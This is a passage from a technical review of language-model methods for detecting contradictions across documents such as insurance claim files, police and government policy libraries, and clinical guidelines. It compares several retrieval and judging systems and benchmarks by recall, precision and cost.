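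Context can also lead a judge to explain away a real conflict. With context, GPT-5.1 found 76 of the planted contradictions in the government policies, down from 81, and Phi-4 found 65, down from 92. When GPT-5.1 rejected a planted contradiction, its reason was usually that the two clauses governed different situations. In the injury claim, a longer extract from the hospital note might mention an admission, and the judge might then treat 13 March as the admission date and no longer report a conflict.

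The best amount of context varied in tests by As Sami and colleagues. Widening the window from one clause on each side to ten raised Llama 4 Maverick's precision on the university regulations from 38% to 72% with almost no loss of recall, but cut its recall on the government policies from 76% to 62%.

### Results by type and prompt

Gokul and colleagues tested four models with a plain prompt and with one that also told the model to think step by step. The table shows the share of contradictions each model found.

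| Model | Two documents, plain | Two documents, step by step | One document, plain | One document, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 83% | 21% | 45% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 64% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 49% | 33% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 39% | 1% | 23% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped three of the models but made the fourth much worse, so a developer who changes models has to test the prompt again. Contradictions in important statements were generally easier to find than those in minor ones. This is a problem for claim work, where a minor date can decide whether a policy applies. All four models were also poor at naming the type of conflict. The best model chose correctly among "one document", "two documents" and "three documents" 40% of the time, less than the 42% it would have scored by always answering "one document".

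In these tests, contradictions within one document were the hardest to find and those between two documents the easiest. Mantravadi and colleagues found the reverse, and so did As Sami and colleagues, whose judges found 82–94% of the planted contradictions within single government policies but only 55–59% of those between policies. The way the contradictions were planted probably explains much of the difference. Gokul and colleagues often made the second document a near copy of the first with a "not" added, which is easy to spot. The contradicting clauses planted by As Sami and colleagues were rewritten in the vocabulary of their new document, which is closer to how real documents by different authors read.

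The Claude 3 and Llama 3 models are old. GPT-5.1, with context, found 76% of the contradictions in the government policies with 94% precision, and 86% of those in the university regulations with 88% precision. Stronger models now exist and may do better.

### Conflicts between clinical guidelines

In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) applied the definition for rules almost literally to 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs that doctors also give for heart and kidney disease. A language model turned each recommendation into a condition and an action. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then tested whether a single patient could meet the conditions of two recommendations. If so, and the actions were opposed, the pair counted as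 a conflict.

In 37 pairs, both rules covered the same patients. For example, one rule was to continue the drug for patients on dialysis, and the other was to stop it. In 115 pairs, one rule's patients were a subset of the other's. In the remaining 2,442, the two groups partly overlapped, as when one rule recommends the drug for diabetes with kidney disease and another rules it out for patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Rules like these conflict only for a patient who fits both, so finding the conflict requires a third document, the patient's record.

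The large number probably overstates how many real conflicts there are between the guidelines. A doctor would normally treat the warning about blood pressure as an exception to the recommendation, even if it isn't written as one. One of the printed examples of the 115 pairs a rule against giving the drug metformin below one level of kidney function with advice to avoid it below a higher level. This is an even weaker example, because a doctor who withholds the drug satisfies both.

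On a test set of 226 pairs, the solver method found 90% of the conflicts with 83% precision. Four language models used alone, including GPT-5, found between 8% and 19%. Xie and Du argue that this is because language models cannot tell whether two conditions overlap, but that can't be the whole explanation. In 37 of the 97 conflicts, the two rules covered the same patients, and GPT-5 missed at least 19 of those 37, since it found only 18 conflicts in total.

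The comparison also favors the solver method because Xie and Du built the test set from that method's output. Clinicians corrected the output, but conflicts missing from it were unlikely to be added. The solver also depends on the translation step, which got 80% of 565 rules exactly right. More than half of the errors came from lost context. For instance, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) could lose the condition that the patient has diabetes and become a rule for everyone.

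### When people disagree about the label

A judge's measured accuracy depends on human labels, and people don't always agree on them. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *RegDivergence-101* (2026), two people labeled 101 pairs of medical regulations from different jurisdictions as agreeing, diverging or silent. They gave the same label to 90% of the pairs. The published kappa of 0.85 implies that they would have agreed on about 33% by chance, since (0.90 − 0.33) ÷ 0.67 = 0.85. The wording of the source papers settled six of the ten disagreements, and the other four were borderline. When a language model relabeled 36 pairs, the kappa between its earlier and later labels was only 0.54.

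Annotators agree less when the conflict is mild. In *When Reviews Disagree*, Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues (2026) had six doctoral students label contradictions in 800 pairs of peer reviews of scientific papers, on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). Their agreement (kappa) was 0.64 overall, 0.81 for no contradiction, 0.72 for strong contradictions and 0.47 for mild ones. In one borderline case, one reviewer called a paper's evaluation "a good start" and another called it extensive. Some annotators saw no contradiction because both comments were positive, but the final label was mild.

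Peer reviews are also opinions, and one honest reader can find a paper clear while another finds it confusing, so the definition of contradiction for facts fits them poorly. The same problem arises in a claim file if two doctors disagree about how much work an injured person can do. The reviewer needs to know about the disagreement, even though neither doctor has recorded a false fact.

GPT-5.2 missed 29% of the review pairs that contained a contradiction and flagged 30% of those that did not. Kumar and colleagues had two models separately score the severity of each possible contradiction. If the scores differed, the models argued for several rounds with their scores fixed, and a third model chose between the scores. This cut misses to 19% and false flags to 16% but used about 15 times as much text. A small language model had selected the review pairs for labeling, so subtler disagreements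 may be underrepresented.

People seem to be much better at judging whether two passages contradict each other than at finding contradictions. When Mantravadi and colleagues showed annotators two passages side by side, the annotators agreed on about 95% of the pairs. But people who read the documents as a whole noticed a contradiction in only 43% of cases. This is a good argument for a conflict check that puts the two passages together, even if its verdict is sometimes wrong.

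### Planted and real contradictions

Contradictions in real documents aren't labeled, so most researchers insert their own and count how many a check finds. A 2024 review by Schumann and Marx Gómez of 46 studies on regulatory conflicts found that 87% of the conflict cases were synthetic, according to Sami and colleagues.

Planted contradictions differ from real ones. Mantravadi and colleagues generated theirs with a prompt that requires a hard, direct contradiction and bans words such as "however", "may" and "sometimes", which are common in real policies. Numbers and dates account for about a third of the contradictions in their set, but more than half of the Wikipedia conflicts that Semnani and colleagues collected.

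Some tests also remove passages that only look like contradictions. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) removed release notes, change logs and notices about outdated features from the documentation of 16 software projects before planting contradictions in it. Those pages conflict with the rest by design, so keeping them would have made the answer key unreliable. But a policy library has many such pages, and a check that scores well without them may raise many false alarms there.

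As Sami and colleagues faced a related problem, because a planted clause can clash with clauses other than its intended partner. They did not count these detections as false alarms, which may make their precision look higher than a reviewer would find it.

Tests with real contradictions have a different bias, toward conflicts that somebody has already noticed. *WikiContradict* (2024), for example, started from inconsistencies that Wikipedia editors had tagged, and annotators checked that each tag was valid. *Discovering inconsistencies in documents with long-context LLMs* used both real and fabricated inconsistencies in up to 300 technical documents on Swiss radioactive waste, so results on the two kinds can be compared.

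In real policies, As Sami and colleagues also looked for unknown contradictions and confirmed five, three at the university and two in US Defense Department personnel rules. Four models had to vote on each candidate before a person checked it, so nobody knows how many the models missed. One of the five is open to argument. A regulation requires employees to be "in pay status" to receive any raise, yet it promises those returning from unpaid leave the mandatory raises they missed. An HR officer could reconcile the two by granting the raises on the day the employee returns.

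### Three copies of one mistake

Finding a contradiction does not establish which passage is right. The number of documents on each side can be strong evidence if they were written independently. Suppose three hospital notes in the injury file give 13 March and one employer's report gives 3 March. Assume that each record is right 90% of the time, that a wrong record gives the other date, and that the two dates were equally likely beforehand. If the four people who wrote the records worked independently, each note multiplies the odds of 13 March by 9 and the report divides them by 9. The odds of 13 March are then 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

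If staff copied the second and third notes from the first, those notes add no evidence. The odds are then 9 ÷ 9, or even, and the reviewer has one record against another. Tests by Kurfalı and Östling showed that language models tend to count the copies anyway.

Identical wording, a shared typing error or a note's editing history can reveal copying, but agreement alone can't. The solver that Xie and Du used labels two rules as redundant if they have the same conditions and action, which helps someone tidy a collection of guidelines. Two medical societies may have reached the same advice separately, though, and then their agreement is evidence for that advice.

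Documents can also share a source without sharing any text. *ARCagent* (2026), a system for answering clinical questions, includes a case in which two guidelines on chronic fatigue syndrome reach different conclusions about a talking therapy from the same trial data. If ten more guidelines relied on those trials and agreed with one of the two, all twelve would still be based on one set of trials.

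Copies also inflate the number of conflicts. Each of the three hospital notes contradicts the employer's report, so a check that compares documents in pairs would report three conflicts. If it groups the copies first, the reviewer sees one conflict, with one original record on each side.

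## Finding contradictory passages in a large collection

A judge compares two passages at a time, and a large collection contains too many pairs to judge them all. M passages make M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling a collection roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The 1,755 local government policy clauses that As Sami and colleagues searched make about 1.54 million pairs. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) split the policy library of one US police department into 19,737 passages, which make about 195 million pairs.

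Cost is one obstacle. Baker and colleagues paid $12.86 for a model to judge 4,807 pairs, and at that rate judging the whole library would cost about $520,000. A cheaper model could bring this down to thousands of dollars, but even a model that wrongly flagged only one pair in 10,000 would report more than 19,000 false conflicts.

Claim files are smaller. Twenty documents of ten passages each make 19,900 pairs, which would cost about $53 to check at the same rate. A file that size may also fit into a single prompt. An insurer might pay $53 to check a large claim, but not to check each of thousands of small ones. Adding 50 passages to the police library creates about 1 million new pairs, so checking only those avoids rechecking all 195 million. One million is still too many, so a conflict check must pick out the pairs most likely to conflict.

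### Similarity search and its blind spot

Similarity search is the usual way to find passages that might contradict each other. Retrieving the 25 nearest neighbors of each of the 1,755 government clauses would return 43,875 results. Many are duplicates, because two clauses are often among each other's nearest neighbors. Removing the duplicates leaves about 31,000 candidate pairs, or 2% of all possible pairs.

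This works well when contradictory passages use the same words. In the police library, a rule with a 20-hour minimum and another with a 16-hour minimum were each other's nearest neighbors. But another rule bars narcotics officers from wearing a uniform off duty, while a fourth requires a uniform on extra-duty jobs. A narcotics officer who takes an extra-duty job can't follow both, yet neither rule was among the other's 20 nearest neighbors. The search could also miss a contradiction in the injury claim if the hospital note, dated 15 March, said only that the patient "hurt his back two days ago". That would put the injury on 13 March, not the employer's date of 3 March, but the note wouldn't state a date of injury.

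Long passages make this worse. A passage in the police library often contains several unrelated requirements, and its embedding reflects all of them, so the search may rank it behind passages that only discuss the right topic.

Similarity search also tends to rank passages that agree with the query above passages that contradict it. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SparseCL*, argued that closeness cannot in principle represent contradiction. Suppose one passage says that a town had 1,200 residents, a second says the same in other words, and a third says 1,400. The first two both contradict the third, so if closeness meant contradiction, both would have to be close to the third. They would then also be close to each other, and the search would wrongly treat them as contradictory.

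In *MOLDCAST*, Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) took pairs of sentences from before and after a factual change in real Wikipedia edits, paraphrased one of them, and used the paraphrase as the query. Ordinary similarity search ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one for only 1.2% of 3,932 queries. If the check passes 25 neighbors to a judge, the judge still receives a contradiction that ranks second, but if staff have copied an agreeing note into 30 places, the copies could fill all 25 positions.

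Other tests had similar results. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) found that standard embedding models matched arguments by topic regardless of which side they took, even when the instructions specified a side. Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated a study in which most search models handled negation no better than chance. Only models that process the query and candidate texts together did reasonably well. These models are too slow to run on a whole library. In tests by Xu, Lin and colleagues, processing each pair together took at least 200 times as long as comparing embeddings.

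Some researchers have trained embeddings to respond to contradiction directly. MOLDCAST, the system that Banerjee and Usbeck built, adds a second term to the similarity score:

score = cosine similarity + α × clash

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how close two embeddings are, and α sets the weight of the clash. A trained model gives each passage a set of values, and the clash is high when two passages' values are very different and zero when they match. Two paraphrases can therefore both clash with a third passage without clashing with each other.

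On the Wikipedia edits, MOLDCAST ranked the contradiction above the agreeing sentence for 39.9% of queries, compared with 12.1% for Xu, Lin and colleagues' method. The values mainly encode which numbers appear in a sentence. This suits dates and amounts, but the values ignore the size of the numbers, so "about 1,200" and "1,250" look as contradictory as "1,200" and "9,000". An insurer would get many false alarms from rounded figures.

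### How CLASH searches

CLASH, the system that As Sami and colleagues built, keeps ordinary embeddings but changes the text that goes into them. It has five steps:

1. A language model writes one sentence about each clause, explaining what the clause does and whom it applies to. It sees a summary of the document and the two clauses on either side. The system adds this sentence to the front of the clause.
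2. The system computes an embedding of the expanded clause, and a similarity search finds its 50 nearest neighbors.
3. A language model writes a hypothetical clause that would contradict the original. The system uses it to rerank the 50 neighbors and keeps the top 25.
4. GPT-5 mini, a small and fast model, screens the candidate pairs in batches and keeps any that might plausibly conflict.
5. Another model judges each remaining pair, with five clauses of surrounding text on each side of both passages.

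The first step helps because a clause often leaves out its topic. "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about leave, overtime or purchasing. Adding "Establishes supervisor approval requirement for vacation leave requests" brings the clause closer to other rules about leave, even if they use different words.

The third step adapts a method from Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*. Their system has a language model write an imaginary document that answers the user's question, then searches for real documents like it. CLASH has the model write an imaginary contradiction instead. For a rule that employees may not schedule leave in their final two weeks, it writes that they may. The system then scores each neighbor:

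score = (1 − α) × s(c, x) + α × s(h, x)

Here s is cosine similarity, c is the original clause, h is the hypothetical contradiction and x is the neighbor. The two similarities have equal weight because As Sami and colleagues set α to 0.5, though they found that 0.25 and 0.75 worked about as well. In an invented example, one neighbor has a similarity of 0.80 to the clause and 0.70 to the hypothetical contradiction, so it scores 0.75. Another has similarities of 0.74 and 0.82, so it scores 0.78 and moves ahead of the first, although it is less similar to the original clause.

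### How well CLASH works

Sami and colleagues report that the added sentence raised recall from 74% to 98% in the university regulations and from 80% to 81% in the local government policies. Recall here is the share of planted contradictions for which a correct clause appeared among the top 20 results. Removing preambles, revision histories and other non-policy text from the university regulations made a bigger difference, raising recall from 20% to 74%.

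Reranking helped more with the government policies, where it raised recall from 81% to 88%, mostly by finding contradictions between passages that used different words. It could add little for the university regulations, since an ordinary keyword search also reached 98%. Many of the planted contradictions there evidently shared enough words to be easy to find.

The table shows the results of the later steps, with the best-performing final judge for each collection. GPT-5.1 did best on the two sets of policies, and Llama 4 Maverick did best on the contracts.

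| Collection | Labeled contradictions | Found after screening | False alarms after screening | Found by final judge | False alarms from final judge | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local government | 100 | 92 | 214 | 76 | 5 | 0.840 |
| University | 50 | 50 | 506 | 43 | 6 | 0.869 |
| Contracts | 409 | 395 | 689 | 374 | 29 | 0.921 |

The screening step is deliberately permissive, because the final judge can remove false alarms but can't recover a pair the screen dropped. The surrounding text helps the judge remove them, though it sometimes leads the judge to reject a few real contradictions too.

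The contract result comes from an easier search, because CLASH did not have to compare every clause with every other. Human annotators had compared 52 nondisclosure agreements with standard statements, for example that a party may keep some confidential information after the agreement requires its return. CLASH only had to find the clauses that contradicted 12 of these statements. The final judge also received no surrounding text.

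For the other two collections, As Sami and colleagues wrote the contradictions themselves. They chose a clause with an enforceable rule, wrote a clause that conflicted with it, and inserted that clause into the same document or a different one. They used a quota to spread the contradictions across seven types, such as changed numbers, shifted deadlines and reassigned approval. Writing contradictions this way may favor CLASH, because its third step similarly takes one clause and writes another that contradicts it. Real conflicts often develop over several revisions, and the clauses don't have to look like deliberate reversals of each other.

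The five real contradictions that CLASH found are therefore useful evidence. Two came from 750 pages of US Defense Department rules, whose 2,449 clauses make about 3 million pairs. In the first, one volume requires a "Fully Successful" rating for a performance bonus, while another requires "Achieved Expectations" with every performance element met. In the second, one volume ranks people on a reemployment list ahead of military spouses, while another requires the hiring official to select a military spouse who is among the best qualified candidates. The models had narrowed the search to 30 possible contradictions, so a person could check them all.

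### Two designs for a police policy library

Policy Central, the system Baker and colleagues describe, is in a pilot at the police department whose library they used. It finds conflicts in two ways.

Retrieve-Judge scans the whole library using similarity search. For each passage of about 600 tokens, it finds the 20 nearest neighbors, discards those with a similarity below 0.75, and has a model judge each remaining pair.

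Screen-Confirm uses language models instead of similarity search to find related passages. When a document enters the library, a small Claude model rewrites it as a list of one-sentence requirements. A reviewer then chooses which documents to compare. The small model reads each section of one document together with the other document's list and flags any requirement that might be related. A larger Claude model then judges each flagged pair. The search is exhaustive within the chosen documents because the small model compares every section with every listed requirement.

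Checking each section against a list of all the requirements in a single call keeps the cost down. In one scan, the chosen document had 54 requirements and the other documents had 885 sections, making 47,790 combinations. The small model handled them in 885 calls, and the larger one judged the 216 pairs that were flagged. *Implementing Semantic Join Operators Efficiently* (Trummer, 2025) reports similar savings from putting many passages into one prompt. In a simulation with tables of 10,000 and 5,000 short texts, the cost fell from over $100,000 to less than $1,000, based on GPT-4's prices at the time.

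Batching did not make the judgments worse overall. In a small test that compared 100 emails with 10 statements, GPT-4's F1 score for finding contradictions almost doubled when it was given many texts at once. A method that paired each text with the most similar one, without using a language model, scored zero, although it scored a perfect 1 at matching advertisements with searches, where similar texts belong together.

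Baker and colleagues tested whether each design could identify how two given passages were related, and then whether it could find the pair on its own.

| Design | Conflict recall when handed the pair | Conflict recall when it must find the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-Judge | 0.731 | 0.418 |
| Screen-Confirm | 0.885 | 0.615 |

Screen-Confirm's recall of 0.615 comes from running the whole system. The 0.418 for Retrieve-Judge is an estimate that combines two separate tests. The search placed the matching passage among the ten nearest for 57.1% of conflicts, and the judge recognized 73.1% of conflicts when it saw both passages:

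0.571 × 0.731 = 0.418

Multiplying the rates assumes that the two steps are independent. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* provides a rough check on that assumption from another system. In a set of 190 real contradictions from Wikipedia, 84.2% of the pairs passed the system's similarity filter, and its judge recognized 67.4% of all the pairs. Multiplying these rates gives 56.8%, while the share that would have passed both steps was 59.5%. The two figures are close, but multiplication may be less accurate on police policies.

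The estimate is probably also too high for the deployed system, because Baker and colleagues measured the search without the 0.75 similarity cutoff. With the cutoff, the scan of the whole library sent the judge only about one pair for every four passages.

### Small samples and lost passages

The test contained only 26 conflicts. Screen-Confirm recognized 23 (88%, with a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 96%) when given the two conflicting passages, and 16 (62%, interval about 43% to 78%) when it had to find them itself. Retrieve-Judge's search recall of 57.1% is even less certain because it represents 8 of just 14 conflicts, with an interval of about 33% to 79%. Screen-Confirm may well find more conflicts than Retrieve-Judge, but the samples are too small to establish this.

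The labels have weaknesses too. A Claude model extracted claims from the department's policies, and a program paired claims that shared some terms. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled each pair, another Claude model challenged the label, and people checked only the disputed cases. Policing experts have not yet labeled the final set of 302 pairs, of which 26 were conflicts, 57 were redundant, 44 were similar and 175 were unrelated. Because every pair shares some terms, the test leaves out conflicts between claims with no terms in common, which similarity search is most likely to miss.

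Of the ten conflicts that Screen-Confirm missed, the small model failed to flag six and the larger model mislabeled four. Long lists seem to have been part of the problem. The small model first read about 6,000 requirements per call. When Baker and colleagues cut this to about 1,500, the number of conflicts found rose from 12 to 17, and the run cost 2.3 times as much. A later change to the larger model's instructions helped with redundant pairs but lost one of the conflicts.

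Ordinary processing errors caused even larger losses. In the first run, 67 of the 127 related pairs never reached a model, so no judge could have recovered them. Parts of split PDF files had overwritten one another, the system had dropped short passages, and some lists of requirements had been cut off. An organization can look for such faults with little effort by checking that every rule on a few pages of its own documents appears in the system's index.

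Baker and colleagues found and fixed these problems using the same 302 pairs on which they report their results, so recall on new documents may be lower.

Adding context to passages and searching with hypothetical text had both helped CLASH, but neither helped here. Searching with hypothetical text found the right topic, but not the right passage among the many on that topic. Passage length may explain part of the difference. CLASH compares single sentences, so one hypothetical sentence can closely resemble its target, whereas a police passage may contain several other rules.

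### Time, cost and false alarms

Retrieve-Judge scanned the library in 4.8 minutes for $12.86. Screen-Confirm took 42 seconds and $0.41 to compare one procedure with another, and 150 seconds and $1.60 to compare one with two others. Baker and colleagues estimate that comparing one procedure with the entire library would take about an hour and cost $40 to $80. Repeating that for each of the 78 documents indexed at the time would cost at least $3,000.

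Reviewers in the pilot said they mostly wanted to compare a document with the few others they were revising or needed to align. Screen-Confirm suits that work because the reviewer already knows which documents to compare. It helps less when someone revises one policy without knowing that a related one exists, which is how many source conflicts begin. Retrieve-Judge could find the related policy, but only if the two passages are similar enough.

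False alarms add to the work of using the system. When Baker and colleagues tested Screen-Confirm on the 302 pairs, it labeled 57 as conflicts and was right about 23, a precision of 40%. Conflicts made up about 9% of the test set, but they are probably much rarer in the library. If they were ten times rarer, the system would find about 2 real conflicts for the same 34 false alarms, and precision would fall to about 6%.

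Retrieve-Judge's results are also hard to compare between runs, because editing a document changes its embeddings and therefore which passages count as its nearest neighbors. A pair may disappear from the report before anyone has confirmed the fix, while old conflicts may appear for the first time. The number of reported conflicts can rise even though the policies have improved. Screen-Confirm compares the same documents in full each time, so it shows more reliably whether a revision worked.

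### Why the recall figures are not comparable

CLASH found a larger share of the contradictions in each of the two sets of policies than Screen-Confirm found in the police library, but this does not show that CLASH is the better system.

Sami and colleagues wrote their own contradictions, while Baker and colleagues used passages already in the department's policies. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* shows how much this difference can affect results. It tested the same similarity filter on planted contradictions and on real ones from Wikipedia. The filter lost only 1 of the 211 planted contradictions, which were made by replacing a name or other detail in an existing passage. It lost 15.8% of the real ones, whose passages had been worded independently.

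Planted contradictions can also have a recognizable style. Banerjee and Usbeck tested two trained search methods on contradictions and paraphrases written by GPT-4. They then replaced the learned information about each query with an average, so that this part of the score depended only on the candidate passage. One of the methods, MOLDCAST, still kept 79% to 95% of its advantage over ordinary similarity search. It had mostly learned what a GPT-4 contradiction looks like, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a method can find conflicts in a real library.

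The searches also differed in difficulty. CLASH looked for single sentences and counted a contradiction as retrieved if a correct clause was in the top 20. Retrieve-Judge had to rank a much longer passage in the top 10 of nearly 20,000. The systems also lost conflicts at different steps. GPT-5.1 rejected 16 of the 24 contradictions that CLASH missed in the government policies and all 7 that it missed in the university regulations, so a better judge might have found them. Retrieve-Judge's search alone missed 43% of the conflicts, and improving the judge would not recover those.

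A fair comparison would run both systems on the same documents, with real conflicts that experts had found without either system. An insurer could build a small test like this from closed claims in which a conflict between documents was found late.

### What each search misses

Similarity search misses conflicts between passages that don't resemble each other, and a strict similarity cutoff makes it miss more. It can also miss a passage when several copies of another rank above it. Some systems, such as the one in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare only passages from different files, so they would miss two different dates for the same injury in one report.

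A hypothetical contradiction helps only if it resembles the real one. Given a rule that the department head approves leave, a model might write that the department head does not. The real contradiction might be a rule that the HR director approves leave, or one that lets employees take leave without asking anyone. Writing several hypothetical contradictions of different types might cover more of these, but would take more computation.

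CLASH would also need changes before it could search claim files. It discards any text shorter than 15 characters, because in policy documents such fragments are usually headings or numbering. On an injury form, "DOI: 3 March" is 12 characters long and may be the only record of the date of injury the employer reported.

Screen-Confirm can miss a conflict if the list of requirements is incomplete. For example, the small model left out "Sworn personnel work ten hours a day, four days a week" because it describes a schedule and doesn't read like a rule. If another policy set five eight-hour days, the system might never compare the two. Screen-Confirm also can't find a conflict with a document that the reviewer didn't select. Other systems find these documents by following a contract's cross-references or by having an AI agent search for evidence against a particular fact, as the system built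 by Semnani and colleagues does.

All of these methods look for pairs, so they miss conflicts that appear only when a third document is considered. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a system that asks a language model whether all the claims in a group can be true together. If not, the system repeatedly divides the group to find a smallest set that conflicts. When neither half is contradictory by itself, the system keeps one half in the check while narrowing down the other, so it can find a conflict that spans both.

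When a conflict involves only a few claims, this method can take far fewer questions than comparing all 435 pairs among 30 claims. In one test on groups of about 30 claims, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 95.7% of the valid claims with this method, compared with 61.7% when it had to pick out a consistent set in one step. But every planted conflict in that test involved only two claims, so the result does not show how well the method finds conflicts among three. The method also starts with claims that someone has already gathered, and finding the right 30 in a library of 20,000 passages requires a separate search.

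## Checking a whole file in one reading

A claim file of 20 documents may fit into a single prompt, so an insurer can skip the search for candidate pairs. The insurer gives a language model the whole file and asks it to list every inconsistency and quote the passages behind each one. The quotes let the reviewer check each reported inconsistency quickly, and a simple program can confirm that the quoted text appears in the file.

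A single reading is also cheap. For *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 read a text with 405 rules five times for $4.92, or about $1 a reading. Judging every pair of passages in a 20-document claim file would cost about $53.

### A total that does not match its rows

Reading everything together can also reveal conflicts that no pair of passages contains. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a US school district's bond disclosure. The table shows two of its four years.

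| Students | 2019–2020 | 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-K | 180 | 176 |
| Elementary | 1,507 | 1,431 |
| Middle | 1,174 | 1,103 |
| Junior high | 838 | 820 |
| High school | 1,509 | 1,517 |
| Stated total | 5,155 | 5,047 |

The rows for 2019–2020 add up to 5,208, which is 53 more than the stated total. The other three years add up correctly, so a missing row is unlikely to be the cause. A financial expert planted this error to test whether models would find it.

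A pairwise check would miss the mismatch between the five figures and their total. If the check splits the table into rows, it finds no contradiction, because any two of the six numbers, and even any five, can be true together. If it keeps the table as one passage, it compares the table with other passages but never checks the table itself. A model that reads the whole table only has to add the five figures and compare the sum with the total. The same goes for a repair invoice whose items don't add up to the amount claimed.

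### How FIND tests whole-document reading

The school table comes from FIND, a test that Lovering and colleagues built at Kensho, part of S&P Global. Financial experts planted one inconsistency in each of 375 documents, and each inconsistency took about two hours to create and review. There are 75 documents from each of five sources: labor statistics reports, credit analyses of planned bonds, quarterly company filings, municipal bond disclosures and nonfiction books. The median document length is 35,000 tokens, or about 60 pages.

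Of the planted errors, 204 involve numbers and 108 involve the document's structure, such as a reference to the wrong table. The other 63 are mistakes of concept or logic, such as listing revenue due after more than a year as a short-term liability.

The model returns a list of inconsistencies, each with quotes and a description. Lovering and colleagues score the list in three ways:

- The evidence score measures how closely the quotes overlap with the passages that the expert marked.
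- The description score measures how close the explanation is in meaning to the expert's.
- The overall score records whether the model found the planted inconsistency. GPT-4.1 decides this, and it agreed almost perfectly with people on a sample of 200 answers (kappa 0.96).

Only the best item on each list counts, so the overall score measures recall. A model can add doubtful suggestions without lowering its score.

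GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 64%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 61%. GPT-5's evidence score was only 33%. Small differences in where a quote starts and ends lower this score, but GPT-5 also quoted about half as many passages per inconsistency as the experts marked, so a reviewer might have to look for the rest of the evidence.

### Longer documents

Newer models find more. Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026) gives an overall score of 76% for GPT-5.5.

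| Source | Average length (tokens) | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor statistics reports | 10,000 | 87% | 92% |
| Bond credit analyses | 12,000 | 67% | 83% |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 73% | 84% |
| Nonfiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 63% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% | 60% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worst on the two longest kinds of document. After adjusting for the source and the type of error, Lovering and colleagues found that the models' scores fell by about 2.6 points for every additional 10,000 tokens. At that rate, a model would score about 23 points lower on a document of 100,000 tokens than on one of 10,000. This is a correlation, so longer documents may be harder for reasons other than their length.

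FIND may also understate the problem. The evidence for the planted errors appeared on average only 30% of the way through the document, and Kensho lists late-appearing evidence as a remaining weakness. To limit costs, the researchers cut the text off after 105,000 tokens, which shortened the longest documents but almost never removed evidence.

Each FIND document stands alone, whereas a claim file combines documents by different authors. Contradictions between documents may be harder to find than those within one, as they were in the government policies that As Sami and colleagues tested. GPT-5.5's 76% may therefore overstate how well it would do on a claim file.

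Kensho's published scores stop at GPT-5.5. The leading models of late 2026 probably do better, but they still have trouble with large spreadsheets. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports scores for GDP.xlsx, which tests whether models can follow evidence across a workbook. Gemini 4 Argon scored 38.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 30.3% and GPT-6 Astra 22.9%. Finding conflicts is a different task, but it also requires connecting figures that are far apart.

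### Errors that nobody planted

GPT-5 also reported many inconsistencies that the experts had not planted. In a sample of 125 FIND documents, experts judged 52.5% of these extra suggestions to be real. On 50 computational linguistics papers, 136 of 196 suggestions (69%) were real errors that the authors had missed. One paper reported a precision of 43.24, a recall of 48.07 and an F1 score of 63.66, which is impossible because F1 always lies between precision and recall.

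These precision figures depend on some difficult judgments. The financial experts at first agreed on only 59% of the suggestions and settled the rest by discussion. For the research papers, two of the FIND researchers did the grading and at first agreed on 68%.

Recall was lower for real errors than for planted ones. Half of the 50 papers had a known error that was corrected in a later version, and GPT-5 found 12 of these 25 errors. Lovering and colleagues also collected 45 financial reports in which analysts had found real errors, mostly in the totals of long tables. The best models found only 7% to 11% of these errors. They involved an average of 19 pieces of evidence, compared with about five for the planted ones, so results on the short school table are a poor guide to how models handle long tables.

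Reviewers most need help with long tables. Experts told the researchers that checking the tables in one such report takes about four hours.

### Adding up tables with a program

A program can add up a long table without mistakes, but it must match each row to the right total. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) changed one figure at a time, by 0.5% to 20%, in the financial statements of 43 large US companies. A program with 15 accounting rules raised no false alarms but found only 53% of the errors. With 30 rules, it found all of them but also flagged every correct statement.

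The extra rules failed because the data left out some lines. For example, a company's cash flow from investing includes acquisitions, but the data listed only its spending on buildings and equipment. A rule that required the two figures to match therefore flagged a conflict even when both were right.

Language models made a similar mistake. Nine of the 14 models tested, each run once, flagged 95% to 100% of the correct statements. The prompt listed simplified formulas for subtotals, which probably led the models to treat the lines shown as the whole total.

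One model flagged none of the 43 correct statements. It found every error when decimals made the altered figures stand out, and 79% when the altered figures were rounded like the rest. The 79% rate is more realistic. Because the sample was small, even this model's actual false alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

An insurer could have a language model identify the rows that make up each total and a program add them. Where the rows may be incomplete, the program should report any difference from the total as a question for the reviewer instead of an error.

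### Removing what the model has found and asking again

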